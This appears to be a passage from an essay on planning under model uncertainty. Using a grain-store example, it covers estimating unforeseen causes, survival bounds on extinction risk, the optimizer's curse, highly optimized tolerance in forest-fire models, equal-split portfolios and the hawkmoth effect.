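Of the 40 recorded disruptions, 34 share a cause with at least one other. The remaining 6 each had a cause of their own, so each would have surprised a planner who knew only about the other 39. If the next disruption is like those already recorded, it has about a 6 in 40 chance of being a surprise. The planner can make this estimate without knowing what the new cause might be or how many causes exist.

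She has to decide what counts as the same cause. If she records every pest separately, many causes will appear only once and the estimate will be high. The estimate may be zero if she uses only the headings "weather", "pests", "war" and "trade", because there may be none that appear only once. The method also assumes that the causes keep the same frequencies, so its estimate can be wrong for a region whose crops or climate have just changed.

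The estimate's most serious limitation for this decision is that it predicts new causes but not how much damage they will do. If the 40 disruptions happened over 200 years, a disruption occurs about every 5 years, and one with a new cause about every 33. The store would be worth building for disruptions with new causes alone if more than 1 in 600 of them ruined the harvest, but a record of 40 disruptions cannot distinguish 1 in 600 from 1 in 6,000. Still, a 15 per cent chance that a disruption has a new cause is large enough to give the council a reason to prefer precautions that work against many causes.

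### What long survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, found a much longer quiet record in the survival of humanity. If the yearly rate of extinction is *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is

e^(−*μt*)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses that record to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If the risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the paper concludes that the risk is almost certainly lower. It also concludes that the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000, which would give a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

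These limits cover asteroids, supervolcanoes, supernovae and any other natural danger, including those that nobody has discovered, which is a great advantage over adding up a list of known dangers. *Extinction of the human species* notes that scientific awareness of threats such as meteor impacts has grown in the last half-century, so a list from 1950 would have missed some threats that a limit based on survival would have covered.

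The objection to the first collider safety argument applies here too, since only survivors can examine their own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this matters by supposing that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past. If that stage could arrive by chance at any time, accounting for this objection changes the limits by less than a factor of two. This is because, if the risk of extinction were high, the few lineages that reached the stage would mostly have done so early, so their histories would be short.

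The result is different if the stage always takes about 200,000 years. Every observer would have a history at least that long, however dangerous the world was, so its length would not be evidence of how safe the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change. Their reply is persuasive, but it depends on a view of how intelligence develops as well as on the fossils.

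The limits help little with planning the grain store, since humanity could have survived any number of ruined harvests. They also apply only to dangers that have not grown. Natural disease is a doubtful case, because aircraft can spread it faster than anything our ancestors knew. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their argument offers no similar guarantee against nuclear or biological war or human-made climate change.

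### Putting a figure on the unforeseen

Where there is no suitable record, people can still estimate the chance by judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years. He gave 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together and 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks. He warned that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low.

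The 1 in 30 does not come from a calculation, and a sceptic could ask why it should not be 1 in 3,000. The fault-tree experiment gives some reason to think that people assign too little probability to a catch-all category, but the newspaper study suggests that someone who spends years reading about catastrophes might assign too much. Writing the figure down at least lets other people challenge it, as with the council's guess about a flawed study.

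*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a single person's judgement with a regular process for estimating the risks of advanced AI systems. Nobody has experienced or even imagined many of the harms these systems could cause. One group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and insurance underwriters, working independently, would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision makers would then combine the results. As the groups repeated the exercise, fewer possible events would remain unimagined. In the paper's mathematical model, this process gives better estimates than using past events alone, under assumptions about what it costs to write and assess the stories.

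Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The US government asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. But the insurers only have to estimate the losses, which they can do from their policies and a map. Estimating how likely such a bomb is would be much harder, and the proposal depends on underwriters doing that for events with no history of claims.

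Detailed stories can also mislead, because added detail can make a story more believable while making it less probable. Slovic and colleagues recall that leading geneticists soon regretted publicly discussing the remote risks of their work, because the most frightening scenarios received the most publicity. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears and raise others, and accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty.

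Planners could roughly estimate how much they have not imagined by having several groups write scenarios separately. If most of the serious scenarios were each written by only one group, there are probably many more to find. This applies the Good–Turing argument to people's ideas, so it would show how completely the groups have covered what they can imagine, not how often the events would happen.

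All these methods are weakest for new technologies. Underwriters would have no claims to learn from, and five years without a disaster would still be consistent with a yearly chance of up to 45 per cent. Disruptions that predate a technology cannot show which new causes it will bring, and our ancestors' survival is not evidence about machines or organisms they never encountered.

Testing can quickly build a track record if the harm would appear separately in each case. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a certain injury, the rule of three puts the risk for similar patients below about 1 in 1,000. Testing cannot build such a record for harm that accumulates over decades or arises only when everyone uses the technology at once. Farmers and governments were using the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had considered the side effects that later made it notorious. Any number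 of short trials on separate fields could have gone well without revealing its effect on wildlife over many years.

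## Whether optimising inside a model makes failures outside it worse

Even a planner who knows how often the world departs from her model needs to know how badly her plan would do when it does. The model's best plan may simply have been chosen without information about unmodelled events, in which case it should do about as well as any other plan when one happens. Or the search for the best plan may remove protection, leaving the region more exposed than if it had never optimised. Thompson and Smith suspect that optimising does harm, and their list of signs that someone is living in model-land begins with trying to "optimise anything regarding the future".

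A small change to the grain-store example shows how this could happen. Suppose the store has ten granaries, each costing 0.2 units in an ordinary year and saving 80 units in a severe crop failure. The planners' model contains only ordinary years, so its best plan has no granaries. A council that tossed a coin over each granary would keep about five and lose about 400 fewer units in a severe crop failure. In this case optimising is worse than choosing at random, because it removes every protection that has a cost but no benefit inside the model.

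Optimising inside a model can also make failures outside it less harmful. Suppose the model includes a 1 in 20 chance of an ordinary drought, in which each granary would save 10 units. Each granary is then worth about 0.5 units in expectation and costs about 0.2, so the best plan keeps all ten. This protects the region against an unmodelled crop failure better than the coin-tossing council would. The effect of optimising therefore depends largely on whether what helps inside the model also helps outside it.

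### Why the option that looks best disappoints

Optimising can also lead a planner to overestimate the chosen option, even when the model leaves out no events. Suppose the council asks for estimates of three lean designs that are worth the same. Each estimate contains a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 unit. None of the estimates is biased, but the council picks the highest, which usually has a positive error and is on average 0.85 units too high.

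This is the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, their paper of the year before, give its size for three options whose true values are equally spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Disappointment as first published | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
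| 2 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The curse is worst when the options are nearly equal, and almost disappears when one is clearly better. The third column is there because the original paper's simulation had an error, which Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out. At a gap of 1, the error made the curse look less than half as large as it is.

The bias grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a textbook that puts it at about twice the standard deviation of the estimates for thirty options. A bias of that size could account for all of the lean system's lead in the grain-store table, where it scores 100 and the store 98. If the planners had compared thirty lean designs, each truly worth 98 and estimated with a standard error of 1 unit, the winner would appear to be worth about 100.

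The statistician Andrew Gelman, whose group had independently studied the same bias, thinks the name can mislead. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) explains that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. A council choosing among three equal designs loses nothing by taking the one that looked best, but it will go wrong if it budgets for that design's estimated value. Gelman's own work concerned decision trees, in which a planner makes further choices as she learns more. She will overvalue the tree if she assumes that she will get the estimated value of the best-looking branch at every stage, so a plan to adapt later can look better than it will turn out to be.

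The decision itself can go wrong when some options are harder to estimate than others. A reader of the LessWrong post made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but each label is off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, 5 fewer than the accurately labelled box contains.

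Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with what the planner would have expected beforehand. If true values and errors both follow the normal curve, the revised estimate is

*m* + *w*(*V* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *V* is the original estimate, *m* is the average true value of options of this kind, *τ* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors. A noisier estimate makes *w* smaller and moves the revised figure closer to *m*.

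We can roughly estimate *m* and *τ* from the boxes. The nine uncertain labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. Two dice would produce a variance of 66.5 even if every box held the same number of coins, which leaves only 5 for real differences between the boxes. So *w* is about 0.07, and the estimate for the box marked 60 falls to 49.4, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

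However, the box marked 60 would again be the best choice if the true contents varied with a standard deviation of more than about 3 coins. Judging from the labels, the figure is about 2, but nine boxes are far too few to rule out 4. Readers of the post raised the general problem by asking where the prior was supposed to come from. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, which is about choosing between charitable projects, argues that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic when people understand the uncertainty poorly, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

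The correction also requires a figure for *σ*, the typical size of the errors. A planner can get one for dice, and perhaps for construction costs, by comparing old estimates with what happened, but she has no such figure for errors caused by events missing from her model. Those errors also don't average zero. The estimates for all the designs on the council's list omit the same crop failure, so every design looks better than it is. Shrinking the estimates towards their average does not correct this shared error. The optimizer's curse is a good reason to distrust a narrow lead, especially when the leading option is the least familiar, but it does not show that the leading option is more fragile than its rivals.

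### Firebreaks where sparks usually fall

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle present a model in which optimising does create fragility. The model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which is empty or holds one tree. A single spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares, while empty squares stop the fire. The yield is the share of squares that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

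If trees are planted at random on a large grid, adding more eventually does harm. Once they fill roughly 60 per cent of the squares, most of them are connected, and a single spark can burn all the connected trees. A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better. In one version of the model, a computer started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest divided into compact patches by thin lines of empty squares, with a yield above 0.9, far higher than any randomly planted forest can reach.

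The sparks in this model fell mostly near one corner, so the computer put most of its firebreaks there, making small patches of trees, and left large patches where sparks were rare. This layout is efficient as long as the sparks keep to that pattern. If they start falling evenly across the grid, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, because a spark is then most likely to land in one of the largest patches. A single tree planted in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Random forests have neither weakness, since they were not arranged to suit any pattern of sparks. Carlson and Doyle call the combination of high performance and extreme sensitivity "highly optimized tolerance".

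The trade-off is easy to calculate for a smaller forest. Suppose a forester has 100 hectares, half in the west and half in the east, and enough money for eleven firebreaks. One break separates the two halves, and the other ten can go anywhere. She expects 99 per cent of sparks to land in the west. If she is right, the best layout puts all ten in the west, dividing it into eleven patches and leaving the east as one. The table shows the average number of hectares one spark burns under this layout, under an even layout, and under one that moves a single break from the west to the east.

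| Where sparks land | All ten breaks in the west | Nine west, one east | Five in each half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% west, as expected | 5.0 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Evenly | 27.3 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| 99% east | 49.5 | 24.8 | 8.3 |

When the sparks fall as forecast, the tuned layout loses 3.3 fewer hectares per fire than the even layout. It loses 19 more if the sparks spread out evenly and 41 more if they move east. The even layout performs the same in every case because it doesn't use the forecast.

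But the tuned layout tolerates a large error in the forecast. It beats the even layout until the east receives 1 spark in 12, about eight times the forecast of 1 per cent. If the only alternative to the expected pattern is an even spread of sparks, the forester should still tune the layout unless she thinks that alternative is more than about 15 per cent likely. She can also keep most of the benefit of tuning by moving one break to the east, which gives up 0.2 hectares in the expected case but nearly halves the loss in the others.

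Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found a similar trade-off in a larger forest model. They argued that maximising the average yield is dangerous even if the forester knows exactly where sparks will fall, because the best layout still allows occasional ruinous fires. They proposed using a utility function that penalises large losses more than in proportion to the trees lost. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, maximising the average gave a yield of 0.904. A cautious forester got 0.900 and a very cautious one 0.888, and both had far fewer huge fires.

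Newman and colleagues also conjectured that the cautious layouts would be more robust to misplaced sparks and damaged firebreaks, since their largest patches are smaller. They warned that caution could have greater drawbacks in other models.

### Learning from a short record

A forester may have to learn from recent fires where sparks fall. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated designs competing on that basis. They started with 1,000 random forests of 16 by 16 squares. In each generation, every forest had two offspring, with an occasional square switched between full and empty, and the forests with the lowest yields died out.

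Half the forests were "tortoises", scored by their average yield over every possible spark. The rest were "hares", scored by their yield after the one spark that had just landed. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died at once, but the simulation always kept the best 50 of each kind.

In quiet periods the hares grew denser than the tortoises, because they used no squares for firebreaks in places where sparks were rare, and they soon took almost all the available room. Then a spark would land in one of those places and reduce the hares to their protected 50. The tortoises survived and spread until another quiet period allowed the hares to crowd them out again. In runs where neither kind had protected places, one of them took over within about ten generations, more or less by luck. Tortoises that took over lasted indefinitely, but hares that did eventually died out.

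Both kinds of forest were optimised, so the result is more informative than a comparison of tuned and untuned forests. The tortoises survived because their score included rare sparks in proportion to how often they occurred, while the hares failed because they were fitted to a record too short to contain any. A region that keeps cutting its food costs after each good harvest is in the hares' position, and it will look better run than a neighbour with full granaries for as long as the good harvests last. No real planner can fully copy the tortoises, though, because Zhou and colleagues gave them the true probability of every spark, which an incomplete model lacks.

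*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* applies the idea to the ageing immune system, which gradually replaces cells that can adapt to new threats with memory cells for old ones. In the model, a person becomes better protected against common infections but more vulnerable to rare ones. This may explain why old people are vulnerable to new diseases, but it is not yet proven, because deterioration with age may also contribute.

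All these forests are toy models. Carlson and Doyle say that theirs is "at best remotely connected with forest management", and use it because its workings are easy to see. Newman and colleagues report that the ratio of large fires to small ones is much higher in real forests than in the optimised model.

A later paper on the theory, *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes*, identifies a deeper flaw. Firebreaks in the grid model are one square wide, so they take up almost no room in a very large forest. A forester can lay out a plain square grid of breaks and lose almost nothing wherever the sparks fall. On a 32 by 32 grid, two breaks in each direction guarantee a yield of about 0.78 on any pattern of sparks, well below the 0.9 of the tuned layout. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, nine breaks in each direction guarantee about 0.97. The conflict between performance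 and safety therefore appears only where protection takes a lot of resources compared with what it protects. Masks may be cheap enough for a hospital to stock for every kind of outbreak, but a second power grid is too expensive to keep in reserve.

### Equal shares against the best portfolio

Researchers can test this on decades of real asset prices by comparing an optimised investment plan with a crude one. In the standard method, due to Harry Markowitz, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much its returns vary, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. She then calculates the mixture that offers the best return for its risk. The crude plan divides the money equally among all the assets and needs no estimates.

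In 2009 the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the equal split with 14 versions of the optimising method on seven sets of data. Many of the 14 were refinements meant to reduce the effect of estimation errors, some by Bayesian methods like Smith and Winkler's. None consistently beat the equal split when judged on later returns. Using figures typical of American shares, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

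These numbers are less surprising given how much has to be estimated. A portfolio of 25 assets requires 350 estimates (25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances), and averages are especially hard to estimate precisely. If a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten years of data leave a standard error of about 5.5 points a year in its average, which is more than the difference in average return between most shares. With 3,000 months of data, the error is still about 1.1 points a year.

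Optimising magnifies such errors. Suppose two funds have the same true average return of 5 per cent a year above cash, the same standard deviation of 20 per cent, and a correlation of 0.95. An investor estimates their returns at 5.5 and 4.5 per cent above cash. The standard calculation then puts 245 per cent of her money into the first fund, financed in part by short-selling an amount of the second equal to 145 per cent of her money.

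| | Return she expects | Return she gets | Risk if the correlation is 0.95 | Risk if it falls to 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Best" portfolio | 7.0% | 5.0% | 23% | 43% |
| Equal split | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20% | 17% |

The first two columns show the optimizer's curse, and the last shows the fragility of the tuned forest. The "best" portfolio depends on the two funds continuing to move together, so when they stop, its risk nearly doubles, while the risk of the equal split falls slightly. The investor bet on the correlation without intending to, because her calculation treated it as certain and so exploited it without counting any risk that it would change.

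Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington defended optimising in 2010, arguing that the poor results came from the inputs. The tests had estimated future returns from a moving window of a few recent years, which can produce forecasts that no sensible investor would believe, such as a negative return on shares after a bad decade. When Kritzman and colleagues used much longer records, or simple, plausible assumptions, the optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split on later data.

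The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Both imply that an investor should not feed a few years of average returns into an optimiser and trust the answer. According to the rebuttal, she can still optimise, because long records can be good enough for estimating risks even where they are little help in estimating returns. This argument doesn't help with an asset that has no long record, or when conditions have changed since the period the record covers.

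The equal split also relies on an assumption about how to list the options, as does the principle of indifference. An investor who divides her money equally among five banks and one farm puts five-sixths of it into banking, but she would put in only one-sixth if she listed one bank and five farms.

Both studies dealt mainly with wrong numbers in a model whose list of assets was complete, not with unmodelled events. They judged portfolios by their overall record rather than by how they did in a particular crash. They are strong evidence that a simple rule can match an elaborate one when data are scarce. It is a separate claim that the simple rule would also be safer in an unprecedented disaster. An equal split among six shares, for example, would not help much if the whole market closed.

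### When the equations are slightly wrong

Thompson and Smith argue that a forecaster cannot rely on a nearly correct equation to give nearly correct forecasts. They call this danger the hawkmoth effect.

The name is a play on the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions of a chaotic system grows until it ruins the forecast. Thompson and Smith regard the butterfly effect as a solved problem. Forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points and report how often each outcome occurs. Those frequencies are good probabilities if the equations are right, but slightly wrong equations can make them badly wrong, and running the model from more starting points only makes the wrong probabilities more precise.

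A pest that attacks the region's grain can serve as an example. Let *x* be the size of the pest population as a share of the largest possible, and suppose that each year's population really follows from the last by the rule

next *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The region's biologists have a formula that is 99 per cent this rule and 1 per cent another humped curve, sin(π*x). For any starting population, their prediction for the next year is wrong by less than 0.0006. Both columns below start from a population of 0.3.

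| Year | True population | Biologists' forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.069 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.759 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 0.787 |

By year 14 the forecast is useless, and running it from many starting points would not reveal this. If the biologists know the first population to within a millionth, all their forecasts for year 14 fall within about 0.02 of 0.787, so the biologists will give almost no probability to the tiny population that actually occurs.

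Thompson and Smith also argue that adding detail to a model can make it less accurate, because each small change interacts with the rest, so a planner who waits for a more realistic model may get a less accurate one. They think this could help people decide, by giving them a reason to stop refining the model and ask whether it is already adequate for the choice at hand.

Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg disputed the general claim in 2019. They accept that small structural errors sometimes ruin forecasts, but argue that the mathematics offered in support of the claim does not show how common this is. Thompson and Smith cite results that the mathematician Stephen Smale obtained in the 1960s, and say that a slightly wrong model loses "topological conjugacy" with the true system with probability one. Two systems are conjugate if a continuous stretching and bending can match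 every path in one with a path in the other. Smale proved that an arbitrarily small change can destroy this match for some systems, and that such systems are not isolated oddities, but he did not prove that almost every model loses it.

A model can also lose the match and still forecast well over short periods. A pendulum with no friction swings for ever, while one with slight friction gradually comes to rest. No continuous matching can pair a path that repeats with one that spirals inwards, so the two pendulums are not conjugate. Yet a forecaster who ignored the friction would predict the next minute almost perfectly. Conjugacy concerns the shape of whole paths and does not measure how far apart two forecasts are or how soon they separate.

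The pest example supports the critics in one respect. The biologists' forecast for year 14 is useless, but the long-run behaviour of their formula is almost right. Under both rules, the population is above 0.9 in about a fifth of years. It would therefore be sound to build a granary to withstand the usual range of pest numbers, but not to leave the grain untreated in year 14 because the model shows a particular population that year.

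Sometimes the long-run behaviour is wrong too. If the multiplier in the rule were 3.84 instead of 4, the population would settle into a three-year cycle of about 0.15, 0.49 and 0.96. At 3.80 it would wander irregularly between about 0.18 and 0.95. So with a 1 per cent error in the multiplier, a model can show a population that is often between 0.5 and 0.9 when the real one is never in that range. Nobody can tell from a general theorem which kind of system the weather, an economy or a wheat pest is. Forecasters can run several models with different structures and see which results change, although Thompson and Smith see no clear reason to treat the spread of those results as probabilities.

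Given this dispute, the planner has to judge whether the hawkmoth effect is likely to matter for each forecast she uses. The case for the effect is strongest for detailed, distant forecasts of chaotic systems, and weakest for averages that depend on stable physical limits. This judgement matters more when she optimises, because the more closely a plan follows the details of a forecast, the more of those details have to be right.

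### When a tuned plan is worth its fragility

Optimising is most likely to improve performance while making a system more fragile when protection is too expensive to put everywhere and the best place for it depends on a pattern that can change. Even then, optimising can be sensible. The forester with eleven firebreaks was right to concentrate them unless she thought the pattern of sparks was fairly likely to change, and a hospital that puts its beds where most patients live is making the same choice. The case against optimising is much stronger if the pattern was inferred from a short record, or if the loss after a change would be permanent.

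Simple rules work better than optimising when the data can't distinguish one option from another, because the planner loses little by ignoring the estimates and avoids acting on differences that don't exist. When there is a long record from a stable source, as there is for daily weather, simple rules do no better than optimising and often do worse. They also don't protect against dangers they leave out. "Keep one year's grain in every district" would help in a crop failure, but "buy food as people need it" is just as simple and provides no reserve.

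The lean food system is the same kind of case as the hares. It ranks first because the table has no row for crop failure, so the fault lies more in the table than in the calculation. Once the planners add that row, the same calculation can rank the food store first. Optimising over a wider table cannot protect the region from a kind of damage the table still omits, but neither can a rule of thumb that nobody designed for that damage.

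When planners can't agree on the extra row, they can look at the plans that scored just below the best one, since the difference is often small. The forester lost 0.2 hectares by moving one firebreak, and the yield of the larger forest fell from 0.904 to 0.900. Suppose the leanest food system scores 100, a system with two granaries scores 99.6, and the estimates are uncertain by one unit. The council then has no good evidence that the granaries lower the region's results in ordinary years, and they would save 160 units in a crop failure.
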